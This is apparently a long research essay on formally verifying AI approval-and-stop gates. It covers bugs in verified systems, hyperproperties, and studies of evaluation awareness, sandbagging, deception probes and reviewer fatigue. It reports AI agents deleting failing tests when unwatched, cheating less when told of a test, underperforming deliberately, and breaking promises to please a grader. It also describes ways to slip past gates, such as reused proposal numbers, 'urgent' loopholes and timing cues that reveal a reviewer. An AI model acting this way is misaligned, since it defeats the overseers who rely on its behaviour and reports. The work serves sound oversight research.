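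Raft divides time into numbered terms. Each server votes at most once per term, so no term can have two leaders. The published protocol assumes that a server finishes handling one message before it starts on the next. HashiCorp Raft mostly works this way, but it uses a separate thread for heartbeats, the messages a leader sends to show that it is still active. A server can therefore handle a heartbeat while it is still handling another message.

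Suppose a server in term 4 receives a heartbeat from term 5 and a request to vote in term 6. The heartbeat thread checks that 5 is higher than the current term. Before it records term 5, the main thread moves the server to term 6 and votes. The heartbeat thread then sets the term back to 5. When the server reaches term 6 again, it has no record of its vote and can vote a second time. In Antithesis's logs, two servers win the election for the same term.

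A developer could easily make this mistake with a stop button by handling stop orders on a separate thread to make halts faster. The main thread could then check that the halted flag is off and execute the action after the other thread has turned the flag on. As with a cached permission, the check and the execution are no longer the single step assumed in the proof of S2.

### Seven lines that the proof did not need

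IronFleet is supposed to behave like a single server that handles requests one at a time, a property called linearizability. A client that gets no answer resends its request, so the server has to detect repeats. Otherwise one request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's server did detect repeats, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to turn detection off, and the program still passed verification.

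The researchers also confirmed the gap by combining IronFleet's specification with that of a counter application supplied with it, and proving that the counter could reach any value after a single operation.

IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification does not guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once, and said they had known this. They did not consider it a bug, because their understanding of linearizability does not include that guarantee and the application could filter out repeated requests itself. They added a clarifying comment to the code. Fonseca and colleagues still call it a bug because applications generally expect the guarantee. Nobody disputes that the original server worked, but a later change could have broken it without causing the proof to fail.

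S1 has the same gap, which the gate can close by deleting each number from its approved list after executing the action. If another developer removes that step to keep a complete history, S1 still holds and the verifier accepts the change, but the gate can now pay the same invoice every day.

Requirements can also be missing for whole parts of a program. Two of the three bugs in HashiCorp Raft were in features that Raft's formal specification does not cover. One of these features lets a leader hand leadership to another server, for instance during an upgrade. If the leader loses its position partway through the transfer, a "transfer in progress" flag stays on. If that server later becomes leader again, it refuses all requests until someone restarts it.

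An overseer's console could have the same fault. Suppose a developer adds a feature that lets overseers hand the queue to a colleague at the end of a shift. If the first overseer logs out halfway through the handover, the console stays locked and nobody can decide the waiting proposals. L1 (every proposal gets a decision) now fails, although the proof is still correct for a model in which overseers never change shifts.

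### A dispute over verified cryptography

A specification can also require the wrong thing. In one of Chapar's example programs, a client reads a post announcing a new photo and then reads the photo. The program was supposed to check that the photo was not missing, but it checked the post instead, which it had already found, so the check could never fail.

A similar mistake in the small protocol would be to prove □((execute(a) ∧ approved(a)) → approved(a)). This formula is true of every gate, including one that executes everything, but at a glance it can be misread as requiring approval for every executed action.

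*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports more serious mistakes in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. Current versions of the paper call the developer CE Labs, which is a company Cryspen spun off in June 2026 (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026). The paper lists thirteen vulnerabilities. Nine are in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and four are in specifications or proofs.

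One of the four involves ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers from 0 to 3,328 into d bits and later expands them. Both operations divide and round to the nearest whole number, so each should add half the divisor before dividing. Compression divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Expansion divides by 2ᵈ, so it should add half of 2ᵈ. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) shows that the specification adds 1,664 there too. With d = 1, it expands 0 to 832 instead of 0.

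The program used the right formula, so it did not match its specification. A completed proof attempt would have exposed the mismatch, but the build settings made the verifier accept that part of the library without checking it. The settings also skipped the check of a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit, because checking it was slow. The project's documentation still listed the module containing this lemma as fully verified.

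On 12 February 2026, Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen replied to Kobeissi's earlier findings with a post, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writing that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" (Bhargavan, 2026). The bugs reported until then were in unverified parts, and Bhargavan took responsibility for one of them. Bhargavan also stressed that libcrux is a pre-release library, that only some of its modules are verified, and that users must still trust the compiler, the verification tools and the system libraries. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, published the ML-KEM findings the same day.

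Bhargavan's sentence is still true in a narrow sense despite the two ML-KEM specification errors that Symbolic Software reported, because the code itself was correct. But users who read that code is verified will assume that someone has run the proof. Bhargavan writes that every change must pass verification again before it enters the library, which conflicts with Symbolic Software's report that it found no automated build that enabled the slow proofs.

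Both sides have money at stake. Cryspen's business depends on the reputation of verified software. Symbolic Software sells security audits and publishes a competitor to hpke-rs that it advertises as faster. It also accuses Cryspen of closing its proposed fixes and blocking its account, which is hard to judge from outside. The technical findings are easier to check, for example by confirming that 1,664 divided by 2 is 832. Cryspen also accepted some of the reports. In its security advisory of 12 February, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, Cryspen credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs it fixed, and Symbolic Software notes that Cryspen fixed two more in March.

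### Tools that report success

The program that checks a proof can fail too. IronFleet came with a build tool that ran the verifier on each file and read its output. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier printed its usual line with the number of errors, then a second line about the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the first line, found no errors, and built the program, even if the program asserted a falsehood.

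This problem might have stayed rare, but IronFleet also shipped its prover with incompatible libraries, which made the prover crash at startup. Together, the two bugs let the tool approve programs without checking them. Fonseca and colleagues fixed the first bug by making the tool check for a crash before counting errors. Because of a third bug, the verifier reported that files had passed when a user interrupted it.

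Suppose a developer adds a Resume button to the small protocol, which should make the proof of S2 fail. If the prover runs out of memory first and the build tool treats this as success, the company will install the new gate believing that S2 still holds. A build tool that reports success only after the prover completes the proof would avoid this.

Verification also often involves translating the program into another language, and the translation may not be faithful. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust programs into F*, a language with a built-in prover. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) demonstrates several gaps in hax, using small programs written for the purpose. One gap involves statements that the developer marks as assumptions, which have no effect when the program runs but which F* accepts as facts. A false assumption may contradict the rest of the program, and anything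 can be proved from a contradiction. F* accepted a program that set a bit it should have cleared, because the next line assumed that the bit was clear. Symbolic Software also found that hax does prove facts about simpler code, such as arithmetic within stated limits.

Even a faithful translation needs other software to run it. Ten AI agents used Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, to write and verify a file-compression library called lean-zip. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported a flaw in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is close to the largest number the computer can hold, the sum wraps round to a small number. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and tries to read a vast amount of data into them. A specially made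 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the flaw. It affected all Lean 4 versions up to then, and no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed it, since proofs in Lean assume that the runtime works.

### Limits that the model does not have

Mathematical models usually have unlimited memory and numbers of any size. One function in Verdi listed the commands that a server had missed while it was offline. The function called itself once for each command, and each call used more of the stack, a memory area of limited size. When a server had missed more than 500,000 commands, the stack ran out and the leader crashed. The remaining servers would then choose a new leader, which could crash in the same way, until none were left.

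This bug is unusual because the code that crashed came directly from verified code. The function returns the right list for any input, given enough memory. Bugs in the unverified interface caused failures much sooner. A server that missed about 200 commands crashed when it received a message too large for its buffer. When a server missed about 2,500, the leader stopped answering clients.

A counter can also run out of values. Cryptographic software often gives each message a number that must never repeat under the same key. According to Symbolic Software, hpke-rs stored this number in 32 bits, so it silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. With the ciphers hpke-rs uses, repeating a number can let an attacker forge or read messages.

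The gate in the small protocol also numbers its proposals. If it uses 32-bit numbers, and 10,000 agents each propose two actions a second, the numbers start to repeat after about 60 hours. A new proposal is then given an old number, such as 17, which may still be on the approved list from the first day. If it is, the gate executes the new action at once, although no overseer has seen it. The proof of S1 assumed that every proposal has its own number, and in the model the numbers never run out. Agents can also cause a repeat deliberately, because even rejected proposals use up numbers.

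### Failures that the proofs prevented

None of the 16 bugs was a mistake in a distributed protocol, although such mistakes are common. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems had many more features and users while the verified ones were research prototypes. Still, each unverified system had at least one protocol bug that year.

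Verified code can break a proved property only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the tools contain another that hides it. In the unverified interface code, one mistake is enough to break the property. Of the three systems Fonseca and colleagues studied, IronFleet had the least unverified code, and they found no interface bugs in it.

Verdi's proof covers the code that implements the Raft protocol, and more than eight months of searching found no protocol bugs in that code. HashiCorp Raft implements a proved design, but its code has no proof, and an hour of testing with Antithesis's software found violations. The two searches used different methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is a good reason to ask whether a "verified" gate has a proof of its code or only of its design.

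Fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs to see whether any make it fail, gave a similar result for lean-zip. The tester had removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the fuzzers would not learn that the code was verified. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory fault in the verified code. Besides the flaw in the Lean runtime, they found a crash in the ZIP archive reader, which had not been verified. A tiny archive whose contents were listed as several exabytes made the program try to reserve that much memory.

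The clean result is partly due to the Lean language, which rules out many memory faults in any program. The main theorem about lean-zip is not about memory faults but that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for files under a gigabyte. That theorem alone would also hold if the compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged.

### Breaking the code to test the specification

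A proof checks code against a specification, but there is usually no further document to check the specification against. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) states that specifications "cannot be proven correct". They can still be tested by deliberately breaking the code. If the broken code still passes verification, the specification does not require whatever the change removed.

Fonseca and colleagues call this negative testing. Their tool made random changes to IronFleet's code, such as altering a condition or deleting a statement, and ran the verifier after each attempt. They applied it to three functions and counted the attempts it took to disable detection of repeated requests without failing verification. The averages were 377, 18 and 8,015. Most attempts fail because the protocol and the code that implements it need matching changes.

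Applied to the small protocol, the method gives results like these:

| Change to the gate | Result |
|---|---|
| Execute without checking the approved list | S1 fails |
| Execute without checking the halted flag | S2 fails |
| Never take the Halt step | L2 fails |
| Stop deleting numbers after execution | All four properties still hold |
| Check the halted flag before the approved list instead of after it | All four properties still hold |

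The fourth change allows payments to go out twice, which shows that a requirement is missing. The fifth is harmless, because the gate makes both checks in one step and their order does not matter. The verifier cannot distinguish these two cases, so a person has to look at every change that passes.

In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) measured how much work this takes. Their tool made 118,458 altered versions of 794 programs written in Dafny, the language IronFleet uses. On average, a program's specification caught 82 percent of the changes. One person then spent eight hours examining 284 of the changes that had passed. Of these, 77 pointed to real weaknesses in five specifications, 157 were harmless, and 50 were unclear.

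One weak specification was for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required everything in the result to be in both lists, but it did not require every common element to be in the result. Without the step that adds elements, the program always returned an empty list and still passed, just as a gate that blocks everything satisfies S1.

Testers can also try a specification on examples with known answers. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes such tests on two benchmarks for verified programming, whose reference specifications are meant to serve as the correct answers when others evaluate their tools. The tests checked, among other things, whether a specification accepted the expected answer and whether it also allowed others. They found 13 problems among 189 specifications in one benchmark and 18 among 161 in the other. A much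 slower check that used a language model raised the first figure to 16.

Another kind of test compares the running program with its specification. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) reports such a test on a control layer for AI systems that has a machine-checked specification. Within the first 188 random inputs, the test found a defect that ordinary tests had missed, at the boundary between two subsystems. Later comparisons on more than 70,000 inputs found no disagreement. Agreement on a sample of inputs is much weaker evidence than seL4's proof about its C code, although the paper likens its evidence to seL4's.

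Negative testing can reveal a missing requirement only if the programmers wrote code to meet it. It worked for IronFleet because the programmers had written code to detect repeats, and disabling that code did not make verification fail. If they had forgotten about repeats altogether, they would have had no such code to disable. Similarly, if a gate's designers never thought of meeting invitations as a way to send messages, the gate would have no code for them, and no change to the gate would expose the omission.

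The specification can also get worse after testing. If a proof fails shortly before a release, the developers can fix the program or weaken the specification until the proof passes. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that weakening the specification is hard to notice because it looks like ordinary engineering judgement, and recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code. For example, adding "unless the action is urgent" to S1 might take a minute and make a failed proof pass, but if the agent decides what counts as urgent, it can avoid needing approval by calling any action urgent.

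## Which alignment failures cannot be judged from a single execution?

Suppose an office agent reads a confidential salary file and then writes to the whole company, "The meeting is at 3 o'clock." Whether this leaks the salary depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different. If it always writes "3 o'clock", readers learn nothing about the salary. But if it writes 3 for a salary of $30,000 and 4 for a salary of $40,000, anyone who knows the code can work out the salary.

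No set of permitted executions can express a ban on such leaks. An agent that always writes 3 is harmless, so the set must include the run with a $30,000 salary and 3 o'clock. An agent that always writes 4 is also harmless, so the set must include the run with a $40,000 salary and 4 o'clock. If those are the only two salaries, the leaking agent has no other runs, so the set permits that agent too. The monitors that Schneider studied therefore cannot enforce exactly this ban.

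### Requirements on whole systems

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general definition that covers such requirements. Let T be the set of all executions a system can produce. The system satisfies a property P if T ⊆ P, meaning that P permits each execution in T. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of executions, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H, meaning that H permits the system's set of executions as a whole.

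The ban on leaks is a version of noninterference, a requirement from computer security. For every run, the system must have another run that omits the secret inputs but shows people without clearance exactly the same events.

Average response time is another example. Suppose the average over all executions must not exceed one second, and one run takes five seconds to answer its only request. Whether the system complies depends on the other runs. If there are nine others and each takes half a second, the average is 0.95 seconds, which is within the limit. If each takes 0.6 seconds, the average is 1.04 seconds, which exceeds it.

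Clarkson and Schneider also extended the distinction between safety and liveness to hyperproperties. Finite beginnings of finitely many runs are enough to show that a safety hyperproperty has been violated, and neither extending those runs nor adding others can repair the violation. The limit on average response time is a liveness hyperproperty, because adding enough fast runs can always bring the average below the limit. Every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

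A proof of a hyperproperty may not carry over from a design to a program. Engineers often start with a design that leaves some choices open and settle them in the program, so the program's executions are a subset of the design's. Any property that holds for the design still holds for the program, but a hyperproperty may not. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. A program that always outputs the secret bit fits this design but leaks the secret. Proofs of safety hyperproperties do carry over, because removing executions cannot create a violation.

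### The same agent, watched and unwatched

In two separate runs, a company asks an agent to deal with a failing test in its payment software. The instructions are the same in both runs, except that one set includes the sentence "A safety team will review this session."

| Events | With the sentence | Without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| propose(1), approve(1), execute(1) | Run the tests; one fails | Run the tests; one fails |
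| propose(2), approve(2), execute(2) | Correct the rounding error | Delete the failing test |
| stop, halted | Nothing more executes | Nothing more executes |

Both runs satisfy all four properties of the approval-and-stop protocol. The overseer approved each action before it executed (S1), nothing executed after the halt (S2), each proposal got a decision (L1), and the halt followed the stop order (L2). Programmers sometimes delete outdated tests, so the deletion alone is not conclusive. Only the two runs together suggest that the agent's choice depended on whether it expected a review.

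HyperLTL, a logic that Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) introduced in *A temporal logic of security*, can state a requirement that forbids this. It adds variables for executions to ordinary temporal logic:

∀π ∀π′ : (propose_π = propose_π′) W (input_π ≠ input_π′)

Here "input" means everything the agent receives except the sentence about the review. For any two executions, the proposals must match until the inputs differ. The two executions in the table violate this requirement because their second proposals differ even though both agents have received the same test results by then.

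A simpler formula would require matching proposals only if the inputs match throughout. The pair would satisfy it because the agent's own misconduct makes the inputs differ once the gate reports back on the second action.

The formula is still too strict for most language models, which choose their words partly at random and so may respond differently to the same prompt. A more practical requirement would compare rates, for example by allowing the agent to delete failing tests at most one percentage point more often without the sentence than with it. This requirement is also a hyperproperty if the model of the system includes probabilities, but a finite number of test runs can provide only statistical evidence about whether it holds.

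The formula also concerns a sentence in the prompt, not what the agent believes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses "evaluation invariance" to mean consistent behaviour whether or not a model believes it is being evaluated. This property is closer to what developers want but harder to test, because a model may recognise an evaluation that nobody has mentioned.

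### How often models recognise tests

Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation, and combined the answers into a score. They then calculated AUROC, which measures how often an evaluation transcript scored higher than one from real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best.

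Part of this may reflect who wrote the transcripts. In a separate comparison using only transcripts from real use, all the models rated those written by Claude models as more like real use than the others. Who wrote a transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores.

The benchmark also doesn't measure whether models recognize an evaluation when nobody asks them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. A developer who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognized evaluations less often.

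Removing a model's remarks about being tested does not necessarily stop it from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to write type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the models' written reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The gap in type hints was still 7.0 percent in one model and 65.3 percent in another.

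### What changes when a model recognises a test

Recognising a test is a failure only if the model acts differently because of it, and the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative.

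Telling models they are under review can also change their behaviour in opposite directions. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that when a system prompt announced a review by safety researchers, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, and Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on these prompts. A requirement that only forbids worse behaviour when unwatched would miss Opus 4.7's drop in refusals under review.

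Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in OpenAI's agent safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, so a tester who varied only that would have missed the large effect of telling it what the evaluation was for. Stating the right purpose shifted the agent's success rate in the opposite direction from stating a wrong one.

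Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, describes an experiment in which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal signals for recognising a test. Opus 4.6 then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions. The model may behave better when it recognises a test. Alternatively, checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, including in real use. In that case, the intervention disabled a useful check and did not show how the model behaves when unwatched.

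In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43 percent of audit transcripts showed signs that recognising a test had affected a real choice by the model, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. Paired runs could be used to estimate both the size and the direction of the change.

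### Deliberate underperformance

An agent may deliberately do badly on a test, for instance because a high score would lead to tighter restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. Judging whether it happened means comparing the agent's score with the score it could have achieved.

A hyperproperty can limit how much an agent's performance on similar tasks differs under different conditions. For example, it can require that the agent's success rate when a high score brings restrictions be within three percentage points of its rate when a high score has no consequences. An agent that solves 60 percent of security puzzles in the first condition and 85 percent in the second violates this requirement.

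An agent that underperforms in both conditions still satisfies the property. To rule out such an agent, we would have to compare its performance with an ability that appears in none of its executions, and there is no known general way to state this formally. Developers can train a copy to do its best and compare the scores, but if the copy also does badly, the training may have failed to bring the ability out.

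A gap doesn't establish intent either. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models with the largest gaps were the ones that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test, so they may have misunderstood what the testers wanted. Sandbagging could also distort EvalDetectBench, since a model that hid its ability to recognise tests would get a low score. Li and colleagues did not test whether the models answered honestly.

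### Deception

Some false statements can be detected from a single run. peralice found that when Fable 5.2 described its solutions, the numbers it gave differed slightly from those in its code. A monitor with access to the code could check for this, and "every reported number matches the code" is an ordinary safety property. But this property doesn't distinguish an honest mistake from a lie.

Distinguishing them requires comparing what the agent states with what it represents internally:

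□(states(p) → represents(p))

This would also be a safety property of a single execution if the event vocabulary included "represents(p)", meaning that the model internally treats the claim p as true. But no generally accepted definition lets us determine this from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so the term is not yet precise enough to use in a proof.

Researchers use approximations called probes, which look for a pattern in the activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for test recognition from 16 pairs of prompts, with a real user announced in one prompt and an AI evaluator in the other. In all six models studied, the best probe distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to honesty benchmark questions contained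 no sign that it recognised a test.

The probe's reading also barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a pattern chosen at random. This illustrates how hard it is to match a model's words to its activations, but it does not measure deception, because saying nothing about a test is not a lie. Adding the probe's pattern to the activations did make models mention tests more often, so the pattern was not meaningless.

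Checking a probe requires knowing what the model recognised on each prompt. To find this out, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They tried three kinds of method for predicting the sign from activations. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four benchmarks, and none was reliable. If a developer replaced "represents(p)" with a probe's reading, the proof would be about that reading, which may not match what the model represents.

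### Motive

Two agents can do the same thing for different reasons. If they would produce the same executions in all circumstances, no hyperproperty can distinguish them, because a hyperproperty depends only on the set of executions. If they have behaved the same way in every observed run but would diverge later, testers have to find or create the circumstances in which they diverge.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing what a model believes. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same way as one that does what its developers intend.

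The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task.

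They applied this to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version usually kept its promise when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, so it would have looked trustworthy in most of those runs.

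The documents have to give the grader and users opposing preferences because of a problem in earlier trials. A model that learns only that the grader prefers some style of code may infer that users prefer it too, and adopt it for their sake. When the preferences conflict, a wish to please users no longer explains why the model adopts the grader's preferred style.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3, covering different pairs of authorities and styles. Preference for the grader rose during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, they compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests when Redwood Research trained it. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was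 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

The method has some weaknesses. Training on the documents might change more than the intended belief, and the trend in o3 comes from a single training run. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified that party, but on three of four tasks it indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

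This sensitivity to beliefs can be stated formally. Although the two copies are separate systems, Clarkson and Schneider point out that a requirement on several systems can be rewritten as a hyperproperty of one combined system. Motive in the fuller sense has no such formal statement. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake and one that pursues it as a means to something else, and no known comparison of executions separates the two in general.

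### Two copies in one proof

Ordinary proof methods are enough for some hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k runs are always enough to show a violation of a safety hyperproperty, a system satisfies it exactly when k copies running side by side satisfy a corresponding safety property. An invariant can then establish that safety property, as it did for S1 and S2.

In the small protocol, this method could show that the software does not reveal to the agent whether a silent reviewer is reading its logs. The proof would compare two copies of the protocol with the same tasks, tool results and overseer decisions, but with a "reviewer present" flag turned on in only one. The invariant is that both agents have received the same messages in the same order. If no step that sends the agent a message depends on the flag, every step preserves the invariant. Two identical agents making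 the same random choices will then make the same proposals, whatever their motives.

Like the earlier proofs about the gate, this one covers only what the model of the protocol includes. If the reviewer's logging software delays each reply by a fifth of a second and the agent can read a clock, the agent can detect the reviewer. The tasks can also reveal a test, as EvalDetectBench shows, and hiding the flag doesn't prevent that.

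Software can do some of this work automatically for small systems. Koleini and colleagues built a prototype model checker for part of HyperLTL. Clarkson and Schneider had no complete proof method for liveness hyperproperties, or for safety hyperproperties without a fixed k.

### From paired tests to all inputs

If the requirement concerns the language model itself, developers mostly have to rely on tests. They can run each task with and without the sentence about a review and count how often the agent's choice differs. If 300 randomly chosen tasks produce no difference, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of differences is below about 1 percent, because a 1 percent rate would produce 300 matching pairs only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

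In a system that handles a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 percent would still mean 10,000 differences a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million matching pairs. The calculation also assumes that real tasks resemble the tested ones, and an agent that recognises tests may treat the whole experiment as a test.

A proof would have to cover every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 fragments. The proofs about the gate cover infinitely many executions, so the number alone does not rule out a proof, but the gate has only six kinds of step. A language model computes each new fragment from the preceding text using billions of learned numbers. Nobody knows a manageable invariant of that computation that would imply the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

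It is also hard to specify which pairs of prompts to compare. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Donnelly and colleagues' model put § in 99.7 percent of its answers. Telling the model that it was in deployment reduced that share only to 98.3 percent, but telling it that this was not an evaluation reduced the share to 0.1 percent. A tester who tried only the first wording would have concluded that the model ignored such statements. On another benchmark, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted almost perfectly whether § appeared. A developer listing the differences between tests and real use would probably not have thought to include the prompt's first word.

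## Can a theorem say that an approval was informed or an outcome good?

In the small approval-and-stop protocol, the proof of S1 (nothing executes without approval) depends only on whether approval occurred. People who ask for human approval usually also want the overseer to have understood the proposal and the result to be good.

### What an informed approval needs

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) sets out four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers must know enough about the system and the consequences of intervening. They must have the power to change what the system does. They must be in control of their own actions, which fatigue or a threat can prevent, and they must want to do the job properly.

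For someone approving a payment, this means having usable evidence, time to examine it, the competence to interpret it and the freedom to refuse. A gate cannot detect any of these as events, but a designer can choose detectable events that often accompany them and have the gate block any action that lacks those events.

| Condition | Event the gate can require | How the condition can still fail |
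|---|---|---|
| Usable evidence | A test passed, and the overseer opened the result | The test did not cover the fault |
| Time | Five minutes passed between opening and approving | The overseer was making coffee |
| Competence | The overseer passed an exam this year | The exam did not cover this kind of proposal |
| Freedom to refuse | The console offers a Reject button that works | A manager counts every rejection as a delay |
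| Attention | The overseer caught the last planted error | The next error is of another kind |

Each event gives a safety property of the same form as S1, such as ¬execute(a) W test_passed(a), and the proof is just as short. How well the events indicate the conditions is an empirical question.

### How often people catch errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on Claude Code, a coding agent that used to ask its user's permission before running commands. The 1,053 participants were paid testers working in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If the commands had been real, S1 would have held in all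 910 sessions where the tester approved the command.

Anthropic published these figures to support a product change in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) approves most commands instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. In real use, people approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are harmless, but a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

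*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. Experienced users may therefore be overseeing differently, and counting only approvals would miss their interruptions.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenth of the reviewers' reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, and the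 data include no direct measure of its quality. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. This is suggestive, but a reviewer who finds fewer faults also has less to comment on.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew which code was wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a defect. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, and the other 43 failed at different points.

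| Where the review failed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of these 43 cases, the participant rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Having overseers tick a box to say they are confident would therefore add an event to the log but very little information.

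### Which events are worth requiring

A minimum review time may not make reviews more careful. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. But some may have taken longer because they had found something to investigate, in which case making everyone wait would cause delay without more scrutiny. The result also depends on which interval the gate measures. Among the reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed, the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell. The changes were probably sitting in a queue, but the later reviews would have looked more careful under a gate that measured this interval.

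Requiring a test result has a different weakness. A gate can confirm that some test passed, but choosing the right test requires an idea of what might be wrong. All 71 defective programs had passed a required test. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing cancelled charges would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

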